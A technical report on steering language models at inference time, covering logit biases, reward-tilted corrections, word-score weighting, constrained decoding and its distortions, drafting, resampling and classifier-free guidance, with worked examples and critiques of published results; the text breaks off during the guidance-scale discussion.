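# Steering language models at inference time by reweighting and response feedback: methods and known failures

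## How a language model generates text and where it can be steered

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece of it. Training sets the model's parameters, the numbers that determine those probabilities. Developers can change what a trained model writes without changing its parameters by intervening while it runs. This is called inference-time steering, because running a model is known as inference. *Steering Language Models Before They Speak* (An, Park and colleagues, 2026) addresses three typical aims, which are a given reading level, politer wording and less toxic language. One family of methods changes how much weight particular words, passages of the prompt or internal concepts carry in the computation. Another lets the model finish, assesses the result and sends the assessment back with a request for a revision,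 which is called a response-feedback loop in this report.

"Semantic reweighting" means something different in almost every work that uses it. In *From Concepts to Interactions* (2026), it means lowering an image generator's response to some spans of a prompt relative to others. *Automatic assembly modeling through attention-based assembly feature mate prediction* (2026) uses the phrase for a weighted combination of the features of machine parts, and *Improving Visual Discriminability of CLIP for Training-Free Open-Vocabulary Semantic Segmentation* (2025) uses "spatial-semantic reweighting" for rebalancing the pathways inside a model that divides images into regions. None of these concerns text generation. In this report, the term means any deliberate change, during generation, to the weight of tokens, parts of the prompt or internal concepts. The meaning of "steering" also varies. *When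 is Your LLM Steerable?* (2026) notes that some researchers count prompt-writing as steering, but reserves the word for changes to a model's internal activations. This report also counts response feedback and changes to token probabilities as steering, but not ordinary prompting.

### From a prompt to the next token

The software first splits the prompt into tokens, the units of text that the model predicts. A token is often a word or a piece of a word. In an example from the textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), each word of the prompt "So long and thanks for" is one token.

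The model then turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer updates every token's vector. A token's vector at a given layer is called its activation, so the word "for" has a separate activation at each layer. Activations in the early layers carry little information beyond the word itself, but later ones also carry information from the surrounding text.

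Attention moves this information between positions. To update the activation of "for", the model computes a query vector from it and compares the query with a key vector from each token up to and including "for". It converts the resulting scores into weights that sum to one, then adds up a third set of vectors, the values, in proportion to those weights, so a large weight on "thanks" makes "thanks" contribute heavily to the new activation of "for". Each layer does all this several times in parallel, and each instance is called an attention head. A mask blocks every token to the right of "for", because the model writes from left to right and has to predict those tokens.

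After the last layer the model converts the activation at the final position into logits, one raw score for each token in its vocabulary. Logits can be negative and do not sum to anything in particular. The softmax function turns them into probabilities:

P(v) = exp(z(v)) / Σ exp(z(u))

Here z(v) is the logit of token v, and the sum runs over every token u in the vocabulary. The exponential makes every score positive, and the division makes the results sum to one. Only differences between logits affect the probabilities, so adding the same number to every logit changes nothing. Adding b to one token's logit multiplies the ratio of its probability to any other token's by e^b. Much of the arithmetic of steering uses this property.

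A decoding method picks each token using the model's probabilities. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, which makes the output repeatable but, as Jurafsky and Martin explain, also generic and often repetitive. Sampling draws a token at random according to the probabilities. Each improbable token is rarely drawn, but there are so many of them that plain sampling picks one often enough to spoil sentences. A common remedy is to divide all logits by a number called the temperature before applying softmax. Low temperatures concentrate probability on the most probable tokens and high temperatures spread it out, as the textbook's example shows for a four-word vocabulary.

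| Next token | Logit | Probability | At temperature 0.5 | At temperature 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| all | 1.2 | .44 | .59 | .27 |
| the | 0.9 | .33 | .32 | .26 |
| your | 0.1 | .15 | .07 | .24 |
| that | −0.5 | .08 | .02 | .23 |

Suppose the draw yields "all". The software appends it to the prompt and runs the model again on "So long and thanks for all". This produces a new set of probabilities, in which "the" is the most likely next token at .77. The cycle repeats until the model produces a token that marks the end of the text. Because each chosen token becomes input for every later step, an intervention that changes one early word can change everything after it, even without further intervention.

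### Four points of intervention

The logits are the last place to intervene before a token is chosen. Adding 1 to the logit of "the" (a logit bias) raises its probability in the example from .33 to .57 and lowers that of "all" from .44 to .28. The layers below have already run, so the bias doesn't change their output.

Steering can also act earlier, on attention. Increasing the weight that "thanks" receives when the model updates its representation of "for" might favour a continuation about gratitude, such as "your help". *Improving Chain-of-Thought for Logical Reasoning via Attention-Aware Intervention* (2026) strengthens the links between a logical rule's label and its text. In one setting, the increase scales with the attention already present, and in another it is uniform.

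The model can also be steered at a third place, its activations, by adding a steering vector, a direction associated with some concept or behaviour. Adding one to the activation of "for" changes the input to all later layers. A vector for formality might make "your" more likely, as in "your assistance", without anyone having to list formal words.

Finally, a model can be steered after it has finished a response. Suppose a user asks for the title of a Douglas Adams novel and the model writes "So long and thanks for all the help". A program can compare the output with the title and report that the last word is wrong, and the model can try again with that report in its prompt. If no outside check exists, the model can criticise its own answer, which is called self-correction.

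These interventions need different levels of access to the model. Revising a finished response takes only an interface that accepts and returns text, while a logit bias needs a provider that offers the setting. OpenAI's reference page *Create chat completion* describes a public interface that accepts a bias between −100 and 100 for any chosen token and can return log probabilities for up to 20 of the most likely tokens at each position. According to the page, support for parameters differs between models, particularly newer reasoning models, so a method built on one model may not work on its successor.

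Some methods need probabilities for more tokens than the 20 in that list. *Logits are All We Need to Adapt Closed Models* (2025) adapts a model whose weights are unavailable by multiplying its probability for each token in the vocabulary by the output of a second, trained model, then picking the token with the highest product. Changing attention or activations requires the model's weights and software that exposes its intermediate vectors while it runs. OpenAI's page has no setting for changing either, so in practice both techniques are restricted to models with published weights and to companies working on their own models.

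It is hard to tell from outside where a model's output was steered. *The Invisible Editorial Layer* (Camargo, 2026) gives a short proof. Let P be a model's own distribution over next tokens and Q any other distribution that gives no probability to tokens that P excludes. Adding log(Q/P) to the logits turns P into exactly Q. A differently trained model could have produced Q with no intervention, and samples of text alone cannot distinguish the two cases. Camargo calls the mathematics elementary, but it matters to anyone who tests a commercial system and attributes the result to "the model", since a hidden instruction or a logit adjustment may have contributed. Although knowing which Q to aim for is the hard part, the proof also implies that, at any single step, changing the logits can do whatever an intervention deeper in the model can, except give probability to a token that P excludes.

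The usual alternatives to steering are prompting and fine-tuning. A prompt changes the input, and therefore the activations, but not the parameters. Prompting needs no special access to the model, though *Continuous Interpretive Steering for Scalar Diversity* (2026) describes its control over the internal computation as indirect and often sensitive to surface wording. Fine-tuning changes the parameters by continuing training on new data. An and colleagues credit training-based control with strong and stable effects, though it requires labelled data and computation, and the result is tied to one trained model. Steering changes the computation on a given run and stops when the operator switches it off. These approaches can overlap. A response-feedback loop delivers its criticism through the prompt and differs from ordinary prompting in that it includes an assessment of the response. Braun (2025),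 in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, also points out that activation methods combine readily with prompt-writing.

### Fixed settings and measured adjustments

For any of these interventions, the operator can choose a bias or vector and its strength in advance, then apply them to every prompt. Most activation steering works this way. It takes little compute and is easy to reproduce, but according to *When is Your LLM Steerable?*, using a single strength for varied inputs often gives poor results.

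The alternative is to measure some quantity and adjust the intervention's strength in response. *Closed-Loop Neural Activation Control in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), which deals with models that control robots, uses the engineering terms "open-loop" for an intervention of constant strength and "closed-loop" for one that adjusts. At each moment, a closed-loop intervention subtracts the quantity's present value from its desired value and resets the strength according to this error. To steer height, for instance, the target is twice the initial height. Text rarely has a quantity as easy to measure as height, so the choice of what to measure matters much more.

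One option is to measure the model's internal activations. *FineSteer* (2026) distinguishes global steering vectors, which are the same for every query, from query-specific ones, which depend on the activations the query produces. An operator can use such measurements before the model generates any text to see whether a prompt resembles earlier ones that needed intervention, but cannot use them to establish that the eventual answer is right. In *Activation Steering with a Feedback Controller* (2025), "feedback" refers to an error signal, the difference between average activations tracked from layer to layer, rather than a critique of a response.

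A separate model can also score the text between tokens. At each step, *Reward-Augmented Decoding* (2023) takes the most probable candidates, uses a reward model to score the text with each candidate appended, and adds a multiple of that score to the candidate's logit. Such methods have to act on one token at a time, although toxicity and correctness are properties of a whole text. *Semantic Probabilistic Control of Language Models* (2025) therefore simulates how the text might continue after each possible next token, and reweights those tokens using a verifier's evaluation of the complete sequences. Of the works mentioned so far, it comes closest to literally reweighting language by meaning.

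Assessing a finished response avoids having to guess how a partial one will continue. For example, a program's tests can be run only once the program is complete. Revising the response takes at least one more generation and may break something that was right. The quality of the assessment also limits how well the whole loop can work, whereas a fixed logit bias doesn't depend on any assessment.

### Accuracy, fluency and reliability

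Accuracy is the share of tasks on which the output is correct. Measuring it requires an answer key or some other test of correctness. For example, MMLU, a common benchmark that Jurafsky and Martin describe, has 15,908 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. Accuracy is separate from whether the steering worked. A model steered towards politeness can become more polite but get more sums wrong, and a single score for both would hide the drop in accuracy.

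Fluency is how natural and grammatical the text is. Human readers judge it best, but they are slow and expensive, so researchers often substitute perplexity, a measure of how unexpected a text is to a language model. For a text of n tokens it is

perplexity = exp(−(1/n) Σ log p(w))

where p(w) is the probability that the model gave to each token w in view of the tokens before it. In the running example, the continuation "all the" has probabilities of .44 and .77, which gives a perplexity of about 1.7. *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (2026) offers a plain reading of the number: at a perplexity of k, the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among k equally likely options. Lower means more predictable.

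Perplexity measures how predictable a text is, which is different from how fluent it is. *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning* (2026) compares several continuations. One that consists of repetitions gets one of the lowest perplexities, while a well-formed sentence that uses "carrot" to describe a sound gets the highest. This is a problem for steering because too strong an intervention may produce repetition, which can lower perplexity, while a successful one may introduce unusual words, which can raise it. *On the Importance and Evaluation of Narrativity in Natural Language AI Explanations* (2026) notes that punctuation and text length also affect perplexity. It squares a measure of how many two-word sequences are distinct and divides it by the logarithm of the perplexity, so that repetitive text loses its advantage. Perplexities from different scoring models can't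 be safely compared unless the models split text into tokens in the same way. A fluent sentence can also be false or mean the wrong thing, so *Rethinking Communication Metrics* (2026) treats perplexity only as a supporting measure. Perplexity is useful for catching garbled text, but a low value doesn't show that the text is good.

Reliability is whether an intervention has the same effect across prompts. If steering raises a politeness score by two points on half of the prompts and lowers it by one point on the other half, the average effect is positive even though the method fails on half of the prompts. Braun describes this pattern as a central problem with steering vectors, which on some inputs have a negligible effect or the opposite of the intended one. Measuring reliability therefore requires checking the effect on each prompt and allowing for chance, because sampling makes two runs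 differ even when nothing else has changed. An operator who controls the model can remove this variation with greedy decoding. Over a public interface, a tester may have to repeat each prompt several times, with and without the intervention, before attributing a difference in outputs to steering.

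## Changing the probabilities of individual tokens

### What a logit bias does

Suppose a model assigns three possible next tokens probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and an operator gives the third a logit bias of 2. The bias multiplies the third value by e², about 7.39, which raises it to 0.739 and leaves the other two unchanged. Dividing each value by their sum, 1.639, gives new probabilities of about 0.37, 0.18 and 0.45. The first token is still twice as likely as the second, but the third is now the most likely.

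In general, a bias of b changes a probability p to

p′ = p e^b / (1 − p + p e^b)

The result depends heavily on where the token starts.

| Probability without bias | Bias of 2 | Bias of 5 | Bias of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.45 | 0.94 | 0.9996 |
| 0.001 | 0.007 | 0.13 | 0.96 |
| 0.00001 | 0.00007 | 0.0015 | 0.18 |

A fixed bias does not depend on context, because the software adds the same number at every step. Suppose an operator biases "please" to make the output politer. Where the word fits, it might have a probability of 0.1, which a bias of 2 raises to about 0.45. Where it is out of place, with a probability of 0.001, the same bias raises it only to about 0.007. A bias of 10 would make the model write "please" at almost every such point, quite possibly right after another "please". Even the effect of a bias of 2 accumulates over a long text. A word with a probability of 0.001 at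 each of 500 steps has a 39% chance of appearing at least once, and a bias of 2 raises that to 97%.

The operator biases tokens, which may be only fragments of words. If the software splits "bisector" into "bis" and "ector", a bias on "ector" achieves little, because "ector" is rarely probable until the model has written "bis", and by then it is very likely anyway. A bias on "bis" would help, but it would also promote every other word that starts with that token. Cohen, Samanta and colleagues (2026), in *Frustratingly Simple Black-Box Adaptation of Language Models via Logit Bias*, list many such fragments, including "ector", which also belongs to "vector" and "sector". "Answer" with a space before it is also a different token from "Answer" without one, and a set of biases that they trained to shorten answers promoted the first and suppressed the second.

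Cohen and colleagues cite documentation for the setting, consulted in May 2026, from three hosts (OpenAI, Microsoft Azure and Fireworks AI) and from several programs for running models locally, such as vLLM and llama.cpp. The documentation shows that the interfaces have the parameter, but not that every current model accepts it. The reliable way to check is to send the exact model a request with a bias of 100 on an unrelated word. If the setting works, the word should fill the output.

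### The ideal correction for a reward

Choosing biases by hand means guessing which tokens help. If some reward r can score finished texts, for example 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, it is possible to work out what the correction should be. Maximising the reward alone could make the model produce one high-scoring text over and over, so the usual objective includes a penalty for leaving the original distribution p₀. The new distribution q should maximise

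E_q[r(y)] − τ KL(q ‖ p₀)

The first term is the average reward of texts y that come from q. The second contains the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average under q of log(q/p₀), which is zero when the two distributions match and grows as they separate. The number τ sets the price of separation. Rearranging the objective gives

τ log Z − τ KL(q ‖ p\*), where p\*(y) = p₀(y) e^(r(y)/τ) / Z

and Z is the constant that makes the probabilities in p\* sum to one. Since the first term doesn't depend on q, the objective is highest when q equals p\*. This is the reward-tilted distribution. It multiplies the original probability of each text by an amount that grows exponentially with the text's reward.

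A model writes one token at a time, so the tilt has to act on tokens. Let h be the prompt and the text so far. Adding up p\* over all the ways a text could continue shows that the new probability of a token v is proportional to

P(v | h) × Z(h, v)

where Z(h, v) is the average of e^(r/τ) over texts that the original model would go on to write after choosing v. The ideal correction to the logit of v is therefore log Z(h, v), the log of the expected exponentiated future reward.

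For example, suppose the original model reaches a correct answer 90% of the time after one token and 10% of the time after another. With τ at 1, the averages are 0.9e + 0.1 = 2.55 and 0.1e + 0.9 = 1.17, so the first token's logit should rise by 0.78 relative to the second's. With τ at 0.5, the difference grows to 1.42. As τ approaches 0, the difference approaches log 9, about 2.2, and p\* approaches the original distribution restricted to correct answers.

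Computing this exactly would require simulating many continuations for every candidate token at every step. Two methods from the previous section in effect approximate it. *Reward-Augmented Decoding* uses a score for the partial text, and *Semantic Probabilistic Control of Language Models* uses simulated continuations.

A single fixed vector of biases, with one entry δ(v) for each token in the vocabulary, can match the ideal correction exactly when

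log Z(h, v) = δ(v) + c(h)

for every h that can arise. The term c(h) may change with the context, because adding the same number to all logits has no effect. The differences between tokens may not change. This is plausible, at least roughly, for a token that ends the answer or opens a digression, which might help or hurt by similar amounts in many places. It is hopeless for the token "7", which helps only when the answer contains a 7.

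Cohen and colleagues also prove a guarantee for vectors that match only approximately. The average reward rises by at least

(V/R)(1 − e^(−R/τ)) − R ε √(T/8)

where R is the range of the reward, V is the average variance of the reward among the model's answers to the same prompt, T is the length in tokens and ε is the largest distance between the ideal correction and the fixed vector, after allowing for c(h). With a right-or-wrong reward, R is 1 and V is at most 1/4. For a text of 1,024 tokens the square root is about 11.3, so the formula promises an improvement only if ε is below about 0.022, and ε counts the errors for all the tokens in the vocabulary together. Real tasks are very unlikely to meet that. The theorem explains what makes a fixed vector work better or worse, but the case for using one has to rest on experiments.

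### One learned vector

To estimate δ, Cohen and colleagues sampled many answers to each training question from the unmodified model and scored them. For MATH, a benchmark of mathematics problems, they drew 64 answers to each question and sampled 128 positions from each answer. Each time a token appeared at one of these positions, they divided e^(r/τ) by the probability that the model gave the token. This division corrects for the model writing some tokens far more often than others. The average of the resulting values estimates the token's typical Z, and the token's bias is the log of that average, with a small constant added for stability.

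To improve accuracy, the researchers set the reward of every wrong answer to minus infinity, so wrong answers contribute nothing and τ drops out of the calculation. The procedure needs no access to the model's weights, and it uses only the probabilities of the tokens the model wrote rather than the full list. Applying the vector is more demanding because it has an entry for each of the 128,256 tokens in the vocabulary of Meta's Llama models. The researchers ran the tests on their own hardware with vLLM, so they did not test whether a commercial interface would accept a vector that long.

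On 5,000 MATH questions, the vector raised the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct from 30.3% to 33.1%. The 95% confidence intervals extend about 1.3 points either way and don't overlap, so the gain is small but probably real. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, accuracy rose from 22.2% to 28.9%, but the test had only 45 questions, so the model got 13 right instead of 10. The confidence intervals extend 13 points either way, which makes the result nearly worthless as evidence. Fine-tuning the model beat the fixed vector, as one would expect, because fine-tuning can change what the model does in particular contexts.

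The vector's contents suggest that it raised the MATH score mostly by helping the model stay on the problem and finish, not by supplying any mathematics. Among the tokens that appeared in the steered model's answers, it made 137 more likely and 5,602 less likely. Some of the strongest reductions were for words such as "Question", "Examples" and "Lesson", which tend to appear when the model stops solving the problem and starts writing another one or imitating an educational web page. Greetings, forum boilerplate and invented names also became less likely. A better prompt might have a similar effect. In *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs* (Reddy, Walker and colleagues, 2026), an instruction-tuned Llama-3.1-8B with a plain prompt and no steering scored 39.2% on MATH500, a 500-question subset of MATH. The two tests differ in their questions and prompts, so the scores aren't directly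 comparable, but the gap between them is larger than the effect of the bias.

Cohen and colleagues also trained vectors to shorten answers, using a reward that falls as length grows. They chose the settings that shortened answers while keeping accuracy close to the original model's on a separate set of questions.

| Model | Mean length without bias | With bias | After fine-tuning for length |
|---|---|---|---|
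| Gemma-2-9B | 316 tokens | 299 | 6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 941 | 864 | 466 |
| Qwen3-4B | 1,018 | 1,018 | 276 |

The reductions were about 5% for Gemma and 8% for Llama. The Qwen result is hard to interpret because the software cut off answers at 1,024 tokens. Qwen's answers averaged 1,018 tokens, so most must have reached the limit or come close to it, which might have hidden a change in how long they would otherwise have been.

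Lowering τ shortened Llama's answers further, at first without any loss of accuracy. Eventually the model began to stop too early and accuracy fell, which Cohen and colleagues call over-compression. The vector suppresses "Check" and similar tokens, along with words that introduce a derivation, because checking and deriving make an answer longer. It cannot distinguish a necessary step from padding. It also reflects chance patterns in the data. The token it promoted most was "Personal", which has no obvious connection with brevity. Rare tokens are prone to this because the estimate divides by their probability, so one appearance of a token with a probability of one in 100,000 counts 100,000 times as much as one appearance of a token with a probability of 1.

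### Weights from word statistics

SWAI, the method that An and colleagues propose, gets its weights from existing text and needs no reward. The operator supplies a collection of texts with labels, such as news articles at elementary, intermediate and advanced reading levels. For each token v and target label r, SWAI compares the token's odds in texts with that label to its odds in all the others:

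s(v) = log[a / (N_r + α₀ − a)] − log[b / (N_o + α₀ − b)]

Here a is the token's count in the target texts and b its count in the others, each with a small smoothing amount α(v) added. N_r and N_o are the total token counts of the two groups, and α₀ is the sum of the smoothing amounts. SWAI then divides the score by its approximate standard error:

z(v) = s(v) / √(1/a + 1/b)

The division pulls the scores of rare tokens closer to zero. Without smoothing, a token that appears 40 times in 10,000 tokens of elementary text and 10 times in 10,000 tokens of other text gets a z of about 3.9. With counts of 4 and 1, the ratio is the same, but z is only about 1.2. In the reading-level data, "people", the full stop and "very" have the highest scores for elementary text, while the comma scores high for advanced text. SWAI therefore influences sentence length as well as vocabulary, without an explicit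 rule for length.

During generation, SWAI takes the model's 100 most likely tokens and adds 1.5 to the logits of the 50 with the highest z. This multiplies their odds against the rest by about 4.5. If those 50 tokens together held 50% of the probability, they would now hold 82%. Restricting the bias to the top 100 makes the method crudely sensitive to context. "People" may have a high z everywhere, but it gets no bias where it isn't among the 100 most likely tokens.

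An and colleagues compare SWAI with prompting and with two methods from 2021 that use extra trained models. GeDi, by Krause and colleagues, trains a smaller language model on labeled text. At each step, this model computes how likely the text so far plus a candidate token is under the desired label and under the opposite one. Bayes' rule converts these likelihoods into the probability that the text belongs to the desired class. If the text with "thanks" added is three times as likely under "polite" as under "impolite", and the labels were equally likely beforehand, the probability that the text is polite is 3/4. GeDi uses these probabilities to reweight and filter the main model's candidates.

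DExperts, by Liu and colleagues, trains an "expert" model on text with the desired attribute and an "anti-expert" on text with the undesired one. It then adds the difference between their logits to the main model's. If the expert gives "thanks" a logit of 3 and the anti-expert gives it 1, the main model's logit for "thanks" rises by 2. Unlike a table of word scores, DExperts can respond to the whole text so far, but it has to run both extra models at every step. A guidance scale uses a similar subtraction within a single model.

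The results below are for Llama 3.1 8B. Each task has three classes, and accuracy is the share of texts that a judge model, GPT-4o, assigned to the requested class.

| Method | Reading level: accuracy | Perplexity | Politeness: accuracy | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 37.1% | 12.0 | 56.7% | 18.6 |
| GeDi | 39.0% | 11.9 | 22.1% | 52.0 |
| DExperts | 35.1% | 13.1 | 68.8% | 15.6 |
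| SWAI | 84.5% | 8.9 | 77.2% | 25.9 |

SWAI was the most accurate on both tasks. Its perplexity was lower than prompting's for reading level but higher for politeness, so its effect on fluency is unclear. DExperts came closer to SWAI's accuracy on politeness, and its perplexity there was lower than SWAI's. On a third task, involving toxic text, the two had almost the same accuracy (78.3% for SWAI and 76.9% for DExperts), and DExperts did better on a score that combines precision and recall.

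There is good evidence that SWAI's effect comes from the word scores themselves rather than from biasing arbitrary tokens. When An and colleagues shuffled the scores among tokens and changed nothing else, accuracy on reading level fell by 28 to 46 points. When they asked for elementary text but used the scores for advanced text, accuracy fell from 91.7% to 9.5%.

The comparison with prompting is much weaker because the prompting baseline consisted of instructions to base models, which are not trained to follow them. An instruction-tuned model asked for elementary English would probably do far better than 37%, so the 47-point lead is a poor guide to what SWAI would add to a modern assistant.

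Another reason for caution is that accuracy depends on the strength of the bias. On reading level, accuracy was 64.7% with a bias of 1.0 and 84.5% with a bias of 1.5, then fell at 2.0 and 2.5. The headline result is the 84.5% peak. An and colleagues conclude that the bias doesn't need careful tuning for each task, which seems inconsistent with the 20-point difference between 1.0 and 1.5.

Relying on an LLM judge is also a concern because such judges have biases. A second judge, Gemini 3.5 Flash, gave almost the same accuracy on reading level, 85.2%. Three human annotators recognised the intended level in 78% of elementary texts, 63% of intermediate ones and 73% of advanced ones. These percentages are consistent with a sample of only 17 texts per level. People seem to notice the steering, but less reliably than the judge models. The politeness and toxicity results have no such check.

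### Hard constraints and how they distort

The methods so far make some tokens more likely, which isn't enough when another program has to read the output. A single missing brace can make a JSON object, a common format for structured data, unusable. Constrained decoding checks at each step which tokens could still lead to a valid text, sets the probability of all other tokens to zero, and rescales the rest to sum to one. This is equivalent to adding a bias of minus infinity to the logit of every invalid token.

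Locally constrained decoding produces valid outputs, but with the wrong probabilities. *Mitigating Bias in Locally Constrained Decoding via Tractable Proposals* (Dang, Song and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with three-digit binary strings. Suppose a model writes 0 or 1 with equal probability at each position, and the constraint requires exactly one 1. The valid strings are 001, 010 and 100. The model assigns them equal probability, so each should have a probability of 1/3 under the constraint.

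Masking one token at a time gives different probabilities. Both 0 and 1 can begin a valid string, so each keeps its probability of 1/2. After a 1, the only valid ending is 00, so 100 gets the full 1/2. After a 0, the second digit can be either, so 001 and 010 get 1/4 each. The mask allows a first digit of 1 because a valid ending exists, but it doesn't adjust for there being only one.

The ideal correction from earlier fixes this. If valid texts have a reward of zero and invalid ones a reward of minus infinity, Z(h, v) is the probability that the original model would then produce a valid text. This probability is 1/4 after a first digit of 1 and 1/2 after a first digit of 0. Weighting the digits by these values gives 1 its correct probability of 1/3. Masking in effect replaces every nonzero Z(h, v) with one.

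Reddy and colleagues give a general formula for the distortion. Let α be the share of the model's probability that falls on tokens the mask allows at a given step. The probability that constrained decoding produces a valid text is the text's original probability divided by the product of the α's at each step. For 100 the α's are 1, 1/2 and 1/2, so its probability rises from 1/8 to 1/2. For 010 they are 1, 1 and 1/2, so its probability rises from 1/8 to 1/4. The method therefore favours texts that pass through steps where the model put most of its probability on invalid tokens.

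Well-formed output can thus be wrong. In an example from Reddy and colleagues, the model has to solve 3(2x − 1) = 81 for x and output a JSON object that contains only the final answer. The correct answer is 14. Constrained decoding produced a valid object with the answer 27, the intermediate value of 2x − 1. The model gave 27 a probability of 0.46.

Reddy and colleagues attribute the wrong answer to the mask, which removes nearly all the probability at the first few tokens because the model would otherwise have begun with a phrase such as "Ok". By their own formula, however, this can't favour 27 over 14. Every valid answer begins with the same brace, quotation marks and field name, so the α's for the opening are the same for all of them and cancel out. A simpler explanation is that the format made the model answer without writing out its working. The unusual opening may also have put the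 model in a context that it handles badly. Either way, the model would give the same wrong answer if it had generated the JSON opening without the mask.

Their larger experiment doesn't settle which cause matters more. They measured accuracy on MATH500 with a plain prompt, with a prompt that described the JSON format, and with both that prompt and the mask. The last column below gives their results for a remedy that lets the model write a draft first.

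| Model size | Plain prompt | Format in prompt | Format and mask | Draft, then mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | 24.6% | 20.6% | 6.0% | 19.8% |
| 1.5B | 45.6% | 41.4% | 15.0% | 38.2% |
| 3B | 54.2% | 50.3% | 33.4% | 46.8% |
| 7B | 71.4% | 71.2% | 43.6% | 52.8% |
| 8B | 39.2% | 38.0% | 28.6% | 35.0% |
| 14B | 76.0% | 70.8% | 47.6% | 58.6% |

Describing the format lowered scores by at most about 5 points, and enforcing it lowered them by a further 9 to 28. This is strong evidence that enforcement causes most of the drop. But without a mask, a model can explain its reasoning before it gives the JSON, even if the prompt asks for JSON. Where the format has no place for reasoning, the mask also prevents this, so the comparison can't separate the effect of enforcing the format from the effect of losing the reasoning.

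### Drafts, resampling and lookahead

Reddy and colleagues propose a remedy called draft-conditioned decoding. The model first answers without constraints, then the software adds this draft to the prompt and generates the final output under the mask. With a worked solution in its context, the model mainly has to copy the answer into the required format, so the tokens that the format requires become much more likely. In the equation example, the model's confidence in 14 rose to nearly 1.

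Across six models and four sets of problems, drafting raised the average share of outputs that were both correct and valid from 32.9% to 43.5%. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, it raised the smallest model's score from 15.2% to 39.0% and the largest's from 86.4% to 95.2%. The gains were smaller on FOLIO, where the model has to translate statements into formal logic. The smallest model's score on FOLIO rose from 19.7% to 21.7%.

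Drafting also doesn't recover all the lost accuracy. On MATH500, the 1.5B model regained about three quarters of what it had lost relative to the plain prompt, but the 7B and 14B models regained well under half. Drafting requires a second generation, although a smaller model can do the formatting. If the draft's answer is wrong, the formatted answer will usually be wrong too. Reddy and colleagues reduce that risk by sampling several drafts and taking a majority vote, which raised average accuracy on GSM8K from 78% with one draft to 83% with 13.

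Sampling corrections address the distorted probabilities directly. The simplest is to generate texts without a mask until one is valid. This gives exactly the right distribution but can take a very long time if valid texts are rare. Sequential Monte Carlo is a compromise that generates several texts, called particles, in parallel. At each step, it extends every particle by one token under the mask, weights it by that step's α, the share of probability left after masking, and draws a new set of particles in proportion to the weights. Particles for which the mask removed much of the probability tend to be dropped.

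In the binary example, 100 has a total weight of 1/4 and the other two strings have 1/2 each. Multiplying these by the masked probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4 gives 1/8 in every case, so the three strings are equally likely again. The correction is approximate with a limited number of particles and improves as that number grows.

Lookahead improves the initial choice of tokens. Ordinary masking can fail to produce valid text when output length is limited, because it permits any token that could lead to a valid text of any length. For example, a model may keep opening valid braces and run out of tokens before it closes them. Dang and colleagues prevent this by representing the format as a finite automaton, a set of states with rules for which tokens lead from one to another. They work backwards from the states where a text may end to find which states can still reach an end in the remaining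 tokens, then mask every token that leads elsewhere.

The test used function calls, which are requests that a model writes to other software, with a 128-token limit and four particles. All the JSON outputs were valid, compared with 95.3% under ordinary masking. Generation took 1.10 times as long as it did without constraints, compared with 1.08 times for ordinary masking, so the guarantee of valid output added almost no time.

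This version still checks only whether a valid ending exists. To estimate how likely one is, Dang and colleagues train a hidden Markov model, a much simpler statistical model of text, on two million samples from the language model. They can compute this model's probability of reaching a valid ending without simulating continuations, which lets them approximate the ideal correction. Generation then takes 3 to 10 times as long as with no constraint, depending on the size of the simpler model.

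Accuracy improves modestly. Dang and colleagues asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to write database queries for 500 questions and counted a query as correct if it returned the right data.

| Method | 1 particle | 4 particles | 8 particles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary masking | 59.8% | 65.4% | 67.2% |
| Masking within the token limit | 59.0% | 66.8% | 69.0% |
| With estimated probabilities | 56.2% | 67.9% | 69.1% |

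Most of the improvement on this task came from resampling. Going from one particle to eight raised the accuracy of ordinary masking by 7 percentage points, and either form of lookahead added about 2 more. Those 2 points are about 10 of the 500 questions, a difference that could easily be chance. With one particle, the version that estimates probabilities was the least accurate.

Resampling and lookahead solve a different problem from drafting. They bring the output closer to what the model would write when it happens to satisfy the constraint on its own. If the model can't solve an equation without writing out the steps, even an exact correction will reproduce its wrong answer, and only a draft or a format with room for reasoning will help. Drafting, however, doesn't stop the masked output from running out of tokens. Someone who needs both correct reasoning and guaranteed validity could combine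 a draft with a mask that respects the token limit, since the draft changes the prompt and the mask changes only which tokens are allowed.

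## Making the model weigh part of the prompt more heavily

Operators often want the model to rely more on part of the prompt, such as an instruction to answer formally. A fixed logit bias can promote formal words, but it doesn't depend on the instruction. One alternative method compares the model's predictions with and without the instruction and enlarges the difference. Another changes how much the instruction contributes inside the attention heads.

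### Classifier-free guidance

Classifier-free guidance runs the model twice for each new token, once with the chosen text c in the prompt and once without it. If h stands for the rest of the prompt and the text so far, the new score s of a token v, before normalisation, is

log s(v) = log P(v | h) + γ [log P(v | c, h) − log P(v | h)]

The number γ is the guidance scale. A scale of 0 gives the prediction without c, a scale of 1 gives the ordinary prompted prediction, and a scale above 1 exaggerates the effect of c.

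The same formula can be written as

s(v) = P(v | c, h) × [P(v | c, h) / P(v | h)]^(γ − 1)

By Bayes' rule, the ratio in square brackets is the factor by which seeing v next would raise the probability that the prompt contained c. Guidance therefore promotes tokens that are good evidence of c, and these usually, but not always, comply with c. For example, an instruction not to mention dragons could make "dragon" more likely than it would be without the instruction, and guidance would then promote the word further.

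The method comes from image generation, where earlier forms of guidance needed a separate classifier to judge whether an image matched its description. *Stay on topic with Classifier-Free Guidance* (Sanchez, Fan and colleagues, 2023) adapted it to text. Language models need no extra training to use it, because they can already continue a text when part of the prompt is missing. With the prompt "The dragon flew over Paris, France", guidance promoted words about dragons and Paris and demoted "Queensland" and "1913".

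High scales can favour tokens to which the model assigns very low probability. Suppose token A has a probability of 0.5 with the chosen text and 0.4 without it, while token B has 0.01 with it and 0.0005 without it. The table gives their scores before normalisation.

| Guidance scale | Token A | Token B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.01 |
| 1.5 | 0.56 | 0.045 |
| 2 | 0.63 | 0.2 |
| 3 | 0.78 | 4 |

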